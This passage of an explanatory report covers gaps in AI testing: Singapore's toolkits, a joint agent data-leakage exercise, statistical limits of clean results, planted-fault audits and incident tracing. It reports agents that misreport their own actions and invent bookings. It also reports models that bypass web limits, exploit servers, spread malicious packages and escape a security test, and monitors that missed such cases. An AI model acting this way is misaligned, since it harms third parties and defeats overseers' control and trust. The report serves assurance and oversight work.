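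IMDA recommended ten benchmarks, but six were still in development that January, including all five of its own on facts, law and undesirable content in Singapore and South-East Asia. It recommended none for bias or data leakage, two of the five risks, because these depend too much on the application. That is sensible, but it leaves each company to build its own tests for both.

The starter kit is for text applications, and IMDA listed agents under future work. IMDA has a separate governance framework for agents, which it updated with case studies in May 2026 (AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*). The framework describes risks and good practice and makes people ultimately accountable for what agents do, but it is guidance, so companies can't use it to test an agent.

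| Kind of system | Wide use began | What Singapore published | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 2000s and 2010s | AI Verify, May 2022 | Ten years or more |
| Language models | Late 2022 | Moonshot, May 2024 | 18 months |
| Applications built on language models | 2023 | Starter kit, draft in May 2025 and final in January 2026 | Two years for the draft, nearly three for the final version |
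| Agents | 2025 | Governance framework, 2026 | About a year, but for guidance only |

The starting dates are approximate, and the first delay is mostly due to governments taking up the subject late. Singapore published its first AI governance framework only in 2019.

### Twelve office tasks in two test environments

Singapore has no toolkit for testing agents, but it has tested them in research exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports on one that the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes ran together and published in June 2026. The exercise tested whether agents leak private information during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

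In one of the twelve scenarios, an assistant schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include a reminder to decide whether to sue that company, and only the assistant's own colleagues should see this reminder. Other scenarios involve refunds, flight bookings and public help pages.

The two institutes each wrote six scenarios, and each ran all twelve scenarios ten times on three unnamed models, for a total of 720 runs. They built their test environments separately but shared the scoring criteria, which were narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email contained a software access key. If an agent never sent the email, that criterion did not apply, so the agent got no credit for safety by doing nothing.

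The table pools all twelve scenarios. A run counts as fully correct or fully safe only if it met every criterion that applied.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Both, Singapore | Both, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.1% | 48.7% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| B | 80.9% | 77.5% | 66.1% | 50.8% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
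| C | 46.4% | 43.1% | 57.1% | 46.7% | 21.4% | 22.5% |

The pooled safety results from the two environments agree closely, although Baek and colleagues emphasise how much the scores varied. The models rank in the same order in both environments, and the largest gap is 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. The correctness results differ more. Model B did best in Singapore's environment but scored 15 points lower in Korea's, where Model A came slightly ahead.

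The agreement on safety is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both institutes used the same fourth model to play the user and judge the runs. If that model tended to miss a certain kind of leak, both sets of results would contain the same mistake.

Agents that completed a task correctly did not always handle data safely. In one scenario, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asks for details of the supplier. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run, but none of their runs was fully safe. Agents could also misreport what they had done. One agent told a refund customer about the internal risk flags on their account, then reported that it had not revealed them.

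Some problems came from the test itself. The simulated user sometimes invented details, including a confirmation number for a flight that the agent could not confirm. In the flight scenario, some agents noticed that the website looked like a test, and one then made up a booking instead of trying again.

### The earlier international exercise

Singapore had already led part of a larger exercise with institutes from the same international network. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes testing two models as agents on about 1,500 tasks involving data leakage and fraud, in nine languages. The models passed about 40% of the tasks in English. In an earlier exercise on conversation, pass rates had reached about 99%. The models and topics differed, so the whole drop can't be due to agents being harder to make safe, but it is consistent with the scaffold experiments.

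The network mainly aimed to improve testing methods, and the later exercise applied several of its lessons. Participants in the first exercise found that unrealistic tools could cause errors and might help models recognise a test, so Singapore and Korea later used the kind of software connections that real products use. In the first exercise, the judgments of the language models used as judges differed from people's about 23% and 28% of the time. In the later one, they differed on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 18 of 408 in Korea's. Narrower questions probably explain much of the improvement, although the judge models and tasks had also changed.

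The first exercise is better for comparing languages, and the second is better for finding how an agent fails at a realistic job. Neither helps a buyer choose a product, because the institutes didn't name the models.

### Voluntary tools and their uptake

Singapore's approach has advantages over the American rules described earlier. Singapore can release a new toolkit without changing the law, and the old one can still test classifiers. Working with real deployments is also fast. The pilot went from launch to published lessons in under four months, whereas US bank regulators removed generative AI from their guidance before they had a replacement.

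But part of that speed comes from the tools being voluntary, and a company with a weak product can choose not to take part. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the pilot and the programme that followed it had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, a small number for a scheme open to companies worldwide. However, AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that Changi General Hospital and two other organisations from the first round returned with further projects, which suggests that they found the testing useful.

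There is even less evidence about the software. IMDA counted over 50 interested companies during AI Verify's trial period (CDOTrends' *Singapore Doubles Down on Responsible AI*), but that doesn't show how many used it. In February 2026, the code page for AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* had 308 stars, which are roughly bookmarks. Companies can run the software privately, so the star count may understate its use.

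Independent criticism is also scarce. About a year after the launch, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, judged that AI Verify would probably need wider recognition and adoption to succeed. Most later accounts come from IMDA and the Foundation, which have an interest in the programme looking successful.

In May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers. Participants in the pilot had asked for one, along with standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Accreditation could keep out incompetent firms, but consistent results will be much harder to achieve. Singapore and Korea used the same scenarios, criteria and judge, but their results for how often Model B did its job correctly differed by 15 points. Two accredited firms could easily differ by more if each chose its own scenarios, criteria and judge.

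## How to detect a coverage gap

A company in Singapore could run Moonshot, follow the starter kit and still not know which of its AI systems were untested. To find out, it needs to list those systems and critically review its existing test results. A company or public agency can do most of this without access to a model's internals.

### A table of systems and properties

The inventory can be a table with a column for each configuration in use and a row for each property that matters. A configuration is one version of a model with its scaffold, permissions and purpose. Suppose the bank now uses a language model in four configurations: answering staff questions about policy, summarising loan files, drafting letters, and running an agent that opens files and sends email. The bank cares about six properties, so the table has 24 cells.

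Staff first mark every cell that has a test result. They then cross out the results that no longer support a conclusion about the system in use and record the reason for each.

| Property | Policy answers | Loan summaries | Letter drafts | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious factual errors | Valid | Valid | Struck out: older version | Struck out: no scaffold |
| Treats groups of applicants alike | No test | Struck out: older version | No test | No test |
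| Keeps customers' data private | No test | No test | Valid | Struck out: no scaffold |
| Avoids offensive language | Struck out: saturated | No test | Struck out: saturated | No test |
| Ignores instructions hidden in documents | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| Stays within its permissions | No test | No test | No test | Valid |

Ten of the 24 cells (42%) have a test, but only four (17%) have a valid one. A manager who counted the reports on file would think the bank's test coverage was more than twice what it is.

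Striking out results takes some judgement. A near-perfect score on a sound test can still show that a model is good enough, even if the saturation index is high. The bank strikes out the two tests for offensive language because they use public prompts that the model may have seen in training. A result from an older version might still hold after a small update, but someone should rerun part of the test before assuming so. There is a stronger case for striking out tests run without the scaffold, since scaffolds can greatly change how often a model does harm.

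The percentage is easy to manipulate. If the bank deleted the row on hidden instructions, its coverage would rise from 17% to 20% without any new tests. The percentage also counts all cells equally. The email agent reads documents that applicants upload, so a missing test for hidden instructions probably matters more for that agent than any gap in the policy column.

A whole column can be missing too. The loan officer who asks the assistant whether an applicant looks creditworthy has created a fifth configuration that the bank doesn't know about. Usage logs and conversations with staff are better sources for the columns than the list of approved projects.

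The bank can draw its first rows from its legal duties, past complaints and published lists of risks. Such lists also show where it is unlikely to find a ready-made test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorted 40 agent benchmarks by the risks they cover. It found seven that mainly test an agent's memory and six that mainly test autonomy and control, but none that mainly tests robustness and reliability. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmarks with 13 capabilities named in the EU's Code of Practice. Three, including the ability to do AI research, had no coverage, and another seven had only token coverage. Developers test some of these capabilities privately, as Anthropic does with its AI research tasks, so an empty row in a survey of benchmarks doesn't prove that nobody has tested for that capability.

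### How much a clean result rules out

A valid test can still be too small. Suppose a system fails on a share p of tasks, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the "3/500" approximation used earlier for the bank's summaries, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from medicine, where a small trial without side effects can seem to prove that a drug has none. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites 1995 advice that doctors report an upper bound for complications that haven't happened yet.

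| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Suppose none of the bank's four valid tests found a failure. The two accuracy tests used 500 cases each, the privacy test used 120 letters, and the permissions test used 60 runs of the agent. The upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.6% for each accuracy test, 2.5% for the privacy test and 5% for the permissions test. If the bank wants to rule out failure rates above 1%, only the accuracy tests are large enough, and the bank's coverage drops from four cells to two, or 8%.

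A clean result is less informative when the failure being tested for is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark with 520 prompts. A clean result cuts the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but it cuts the odds of 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time.

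Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes far more trials than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. By Kaur's calculation, 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the bank would need about 3,700 trials of each version. A vendor that claims to have halved the rate of a rare fault after testing a few hundred prompts probably can't know that.

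The formula also assumes independent trials, but many benchmarks consist of small variations on a few templates. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates, with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, they carry about as much information as 158 independent prompts (300 / 1.9). The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Similarly, 100 messages from an expert attacker count as one trial if each message is based on the last reply.

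Published results often leave out what a reader would need for this calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the report did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate for single responses, which are what a customer receives. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. A bank that receives such a figure from a vendor should ask for the number of independent trials, and leave the cell empty if it gets no answer.

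Even a large sample can limit the estimated failure rate only for tasks like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But failure rates on these benchmarks are of little use for predicting how a system will handle ordinary requests, such as a loan officer asking for a summary.

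### Comparing scores with real work

An organisation can check whether benchmark scores predict anything useful by testing the same models on some of its own work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch AI expects from employees, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model fully met the standard on any task.

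The 17-point gap suggests that the index doesn't measure something that matters at Epoch AI. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Few benchmarks test these skills, because a computer can't easily grade them. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use a model as the only grader for this kind of comparison.

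Work can average 65% even when none of it is usable as submitted. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, when the previous versions of the two leading models tied at 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

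The two rounds also show how quickly such a comparison goes out of date. A buyer who relied on the October tie would have had no reason to prefer one company's models over another's, but a month later the new versions were 17 points apart.

The samples are small, however. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a model that scored 50 points below its rival on four tasks and matched it on the rest would average 18 points lower. The tasks also come from one research organisation with its own house style, so another employer might well rank the models differently.

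For its own comparison, the bank could take 40 closed loan files, have two models summarise them, and mix in summaries written by staff. Experienced loan officers would grade each summary by the usual standard without knowing who or what wrote it. If the models tied on the benchmark but received clearly different grades, the bank would read the failed summaries to find out what went wrong, then add a row to its table.

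Looking at the parts of an index first may save some of this work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software, 167 to 164. A company that chose a coding assistant by overall score would have picked the model that did worse on software benchmarks.

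Published tests based on real jobs are a cheaper substitute. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. But these projects come with clear instructions, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which reviews this index and two similar benchmarks, concludes that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

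Comparing work this way mostly reveals common problems that lower its quality. Forty loan summaries are too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 files. Graders who see only the finished summary would also miss that an agent had opened another customer's account before writing an excellent one.

### Planting known faults

All of these checks depend on testers noticing failures. To measure how often they do, someone outside the testing team can plant faults and count how many the team finds.

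Suppose a colleague removes an important fact from 20 of 200 loan summaries. The reviewers find 12 of the 20, a detection rate of 60%. They also find nine omissions that nobody planted. If genuine omissions are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 15 of them (9 / 0.6), and the reviewers missed about six. With only 20 planted omissions, the true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so there could be between about 11 and 25 genuine omissions.

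Missed errors also raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. When the reviewers found no serious errors in 500 summaries, the bound was 0.6%. If they notice only 60% of errors, it rises to about 1% (0.6% / 0.6).

Testers also need to know how often a test raises a false alarm. Kaur compares two hypothetical attacks, each of which gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems. The first also succeeds against 10% of acceptably safe systems, and the second against 85%. If the first attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, but if the second fails, they fall by a factor of only 1.5. A tester can estimate both rates by running the attack on a system with a planted fault and on one thought to be sound, though a sound system is harder to find.

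Researchers have planted faults in language models as well. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, for comparing methods of finding them. Detection depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. A single detection rate from such a test could therefore be very misleading about faults that arise by accident. Extra training also tends to change only a small part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

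*AuditBench* also found that an AI agent running an audit could fail to use good evidence of a hidden behaviour, even when its tool had turned that evidence up. A company that buys a better auditing tool should check how often its auditors, human or AI, reach the right conclusion with it.

Past incidents can serve as known faults and avoid the problem of planting faults artificially. Anthropic used incidents this way after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. It checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

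| Safeguard | Incidents it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Filters on Fable 5 that block hacking requests | 3 of 3 |
| Filters on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | 2 of 3 |
| A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | 2 of 3 |

The last monitor missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the attack as simulated. This shows one way the monitor can fail, but three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even the filters that caught all three could miss more than half of similar incidents (the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%).

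People can only plant the kinds of faults they have imagined or already seen, so a perfect detection rate covers only those kinds.

### Tracing incidents back to missing tests

When something goes wrong in use, the organisation can look up the cell that should have covered it. Suppose the bank's email agent sends one applicant's payslip to another. The table has a row for privacy, but the test for that cell ran without the scaffold, so the fix is to test the whole agent. If the incident had involved a leaked letter instead, the bank would have found a valid test with 120 clean trials. The test could still have been sound, because a fault that affects 0.5% of letters has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 120 trials. In that case, the bank would need a bigger sample.

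Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) provides real incidents for this exercise. It describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude took while staff were evaluating it or using it for their own work. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The right-hand column lists tests that might have revealed each behaviour beforehand.

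| What Claude did | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Put a similar flaw in a simulated website and give the agent an ordinary task there |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Set a research task that leads to a form the user never asked it to send |
| Got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | Make the needed data unavailable by any permitted route |
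| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool | Block an address and see whether the agent looks for another way in |

In at least the last two, Claude met an obstacle and found a way past it when it should have stopped. The bank's row on permissions could easily miss this. Its 60 clean runs might show that the agent never opens a forbidden file during routine work, without including a task it could complete only by breaking a rule. After reading Anthropic's report, the bank could split that row in two and mark the new half as untested, without waiting for an incident of its own.

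Anthropic went further in September and assessed four incidents from its hacking exercises, including the three above. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

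In July, Anthropic first diagnosed these incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It then reran the model from various points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with bias. If Anthropic had kept to its July diagnosis, it might have fixed the network settings and never tested the model's judgement. The UK AISI incident suggests that fixing the settings would not have been enough, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on.

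The September assessment also identifies the missing test, a hacking exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The test therefore detects the fault in the model known to have it. The lower rates are harder to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

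Tracing works only for incidents that somebody notices. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and found the fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that misses about half of such incidents could still find all four by chance, and the searchers already knew what those four looked like.

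The response to an incident can also create a new gap. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped using live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites and was probably the right decision. But the October behaviours were discovered on real websites, and tests on simulated ones may not reveal the next such behaviour, especially if the model recognises the simulation.

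### Failures nobody listed

The table can't reveal a property that nobody thought to put in it. Published tests have the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks by how well people understood the risks they test, and found a strong imbalance towards familiar risks. It warned that systems built to handle expected risks often remain vulnerable to unexpected ones. It recommends more open-ended testing, for example by having language models write new tests or by letting many agents interact and watching what goes wrong.

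Statistics can help a tester decide when to stop open-ended testing. A classic method, the Good-Turing estimate, counts the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If there are 30 such kinds in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%. The reasoning is that if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet.

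*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that testers can check after every session. An ordinary confidence bound will be wrong too often if testers keep checking it and stop at the first good number. The new bound stays valid with 95% confidence whenever they stop.

A test of the method on records of real coding agents used a list of 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to get the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%. Having an imperfect automatic labeller do much of the labelling reduced the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. If the testers chose a coarser list, they would need fewer sessions, because more failures would count as kinds already seen.

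The bank might be able to run 3,000 supervised sessions of a summariser that staff use all day, but doing so for a new agent could be expensive. The method also assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of future use, or differ from it in a known way, so a new group of users could require a new bound.

Someone also has to recognise each failure as a failure. A reviewer with no reason to care about tone would pass a letter that frightens an applicant out of appealing, however many sessions the bank examined. The bank could ask applicants and front-line staff to read some of the sessions, since they may object to what a reviewer would accept. But some harms don't appear in any single session. If loan officers gradually stop reading the files because the summaries are usually right, each summary may look fine, and the bank would have to study the officers to notice the change.

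## What institutions can do while tools catch up

The bank's table had 20 cells with no valid test. Filling them could take many months, and for some properties nobody has built a good test yet. Meanwhile the bank has to decide whether to run its email agent, and regulators have to decide what to demand from the bank.

| Response | What it assumes | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave new systems out of the rules | Other controls cover them for now | Nobody has to produce evidence | Firms move decisions to the systems outside the rules |
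| Postpone duties until standards exist | The standards arrive by the new date | People go without the protection | A second postponement |
| Limit each claim to the tested version, set-up and date | Buyers read the limits | Narrower claims and more paperwork | The limits end up as small print |
| Set retest triggers | Someone finds out when the system changes | Repeated testing | Firms put off useful updates |
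| Restrict release or autonomy | The restriction holds in practice | Lost benefits | The restriction never ends, or staff get round it |
| Pay for new tests | The tests last long enough to be worth the money | Money and experts' time | Models outgrow the tests within months |

An institution can combine most of these.

### Leaving new systems out

US bank regulators left generative AI out of their model-risk guidance. This spared banks a test poorly suited to the technology, but it also gave them an incentive to avoid the guidance by moving decisions from credit scores to language models.

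Regulators could keep most of the exclusion's benefit and remove much of that incentive with two conditions, neither of which requires a new test. The exclusion would end on a fixed date, and until then each firm would have to record where it uses the excluded systems and which aspects of them nobody has tested. Singapore acknowledged in its leaflet on AI Verify that the toolkit couldn't test language models. That was a better kind of exclusion because it limited only what a company could conclude from the tool.

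### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. Its duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies expected to show compliance mainly through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but the standards weren't ready.

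The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties when it came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the regulation's recitals, lawmakers blamed delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities.

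The Commission first proposed that the duties start when the standards became available, or by a set date at the latest, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. That proposal would have let slow standards committees decide when the law took effect. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they can arrive before the standards do, as the last one did. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* described work on the standards as still under way in July.

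Many of the postponed duties don't depend on a standard. The same chapter of the Act requires companies to keep logs, write technical documentation and arrange human oversight, and a company can keep logs without a European standard. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that starting on time would have raised costs sharply, and they feared that countries would interpret the rules differently. These are good reasons to delay formal conformity assessments, in which a company has to prove that it complies, but much weaker reasons to delay record-keeping. It would probably have been better to delay the assessments but start record-keeping on time, which would also have given the standards writers at least 16 more months of logs to work from.

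In the same regulation, lawmakers banned AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider can break the ban by failing to take "reasonable and adequate" safety measures, and lawmakers adopted it before a harmonised standard had defined those measures. They also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. An employer could therefore use the delay to test how its hiring tool treats different groups.

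The regulation also contains a retest trigger. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, but all of them apply if the design changes significantly after that date. A vendor could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. The recital on this exemption doesn't settle whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant design change. If it does, most products built on language models will quickly lose the exemption; otherwise, a product could keep it even after a new model completely changes how the product behaves.

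### A claim with an expiry date

A vendor that says "our summariser is accurate" is making a claim about every version, every kind of file and every future month. No test supports that. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to carry its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. The bank could write a claim about its loan summariser this way:

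| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Loan summariser, model version 4.1, instructions dated 2 November 2026, read-only access to loan files |
| Use | Summaries of typed consumer loan files in English, for officers who also have the full file |
| Test | Reviewers read 500 randomly chosen summaries from this system between 9 and 20 November 2026 |
| Result | No serious errors found. The reviewers catch about 60% of planted errors, so the true rate could be as high as about 1% |
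| Not tested | Equal treatment of applicants, hidden instructions, scanned documents |
| Expiry | 20 May 2027, or earlier if a trigger occurs |
| Triggers | A new model version; a change to the instructions, tools or permissions; a new loan product or group of users; a serious error in use; four or more errors in a monthly check of 100 summaries |

Narrow claims have two drawbacks. A manager who wants to know whether the summariser works may not read them, and a vendor can use a sufficiently narrow claim to avoid blame, because every failure falls outside its scope. But a broad claim has the same limits and doesn't mention them. With the table, the bank can at least see that its scanned files fall outside the test.

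The bank can also have its software enforce the expiry date. If the software switches the summariser off on 21 May, or requires officers to read the whole file again from then on, someone will have to deal with the expired claim even if they never read it. This works badly if staff depend on the summariser so much that managers extend the date every time. The manager whose team would lose the tool should therefore not be the one who can extend it.

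### When to test again

An expiry date mainly protects against changes that nobody notices, such as a slow shift in the kinds of loan people apply for. If the vendor releases a new version every two months, a release will always trigger a reassessment before a six-month expiry date arrives.

Repeating all 500 readings after every update would be expensive, so the bank could start with a smaller check. Suppose reviewers would find errors in 1% of summaries before an update and 5% after it. If the bank reads 100 summaries and does a full retest when it finds four or more errors, it has about a 74% chance of catching the change. If the error rate has stayed at 1%, the chance of an unnecessary retest is about 2%. Reading 300 summaries and retesting at eight or more errors raises the chance of catching the change to about 98% and lowers the chance of an unnecessary retest to about 1%. Neither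 check would reliably catch a fault that affects one summary in 1,000.

Triggers can also discourage good changes. A company that has to retest after every update may delay one that fixes a security hole, and the EU's exemption gives vendors the same reason not to change a design. The bank could require the small check before ordinary updates go live but allow urgent security fixes at once, with the agent limited to drafts until the check is finished.

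These measures don't work if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. The bank should ask for a contract that requires notice of new versions and, preferably, lets it stay on the old version during testing. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get either term. It can still run a fixed set of questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers, but it will miss small changes because a language model's answers vary from run to run.

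### Four levels of assurance

The reliability of a scoped claim depends on who checked it, and outside auditors differ a lot in what they can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show these differences.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Access | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, in an audit of limited length | Limited non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for advanced AI |
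| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well as in the system | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions | Deeper access than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Continuous checking that doesn't depend on the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |

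Depending on the audit's level and scope, access may include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The levels describe how much a reader has to trust the company, so auditors could complete a sound AAL-2 audit and conclude that the model is dangerous. The levels also apply to developers. The bank could learn something about the security and honesty of the company that makes its model from an AAL-2 audit of that company, but not whether the bank's own agent opens the wrong customer's file.

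OpenAI's recent arrangements have some of the features that Brundage and colleagues want. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. The protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Readers of the assessors' reports will need to know exactly what the assessors could see before deciding which level the work deserves.

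### OpenAI's staged reviews and safety cases

Restricting a system's use can prevent harm and also produce evidence about how the system behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. If it had released the model to everyone based on the old tests, customers would have discovered the same failures.

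Limited use inside a company isn't always safe, though. Also in July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI called its original safety framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

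OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these would be safety cases, which argue, with evidence for each step, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour.

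OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. The table is based on the detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In a sealed environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In staff's daily work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
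| External deployment | In products for the public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigations after the event |

At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Before internal deployment, for example, it replays records of its coding agent's past work to see how the new model would behave. For its most capable models, it adds outside testing before public release.

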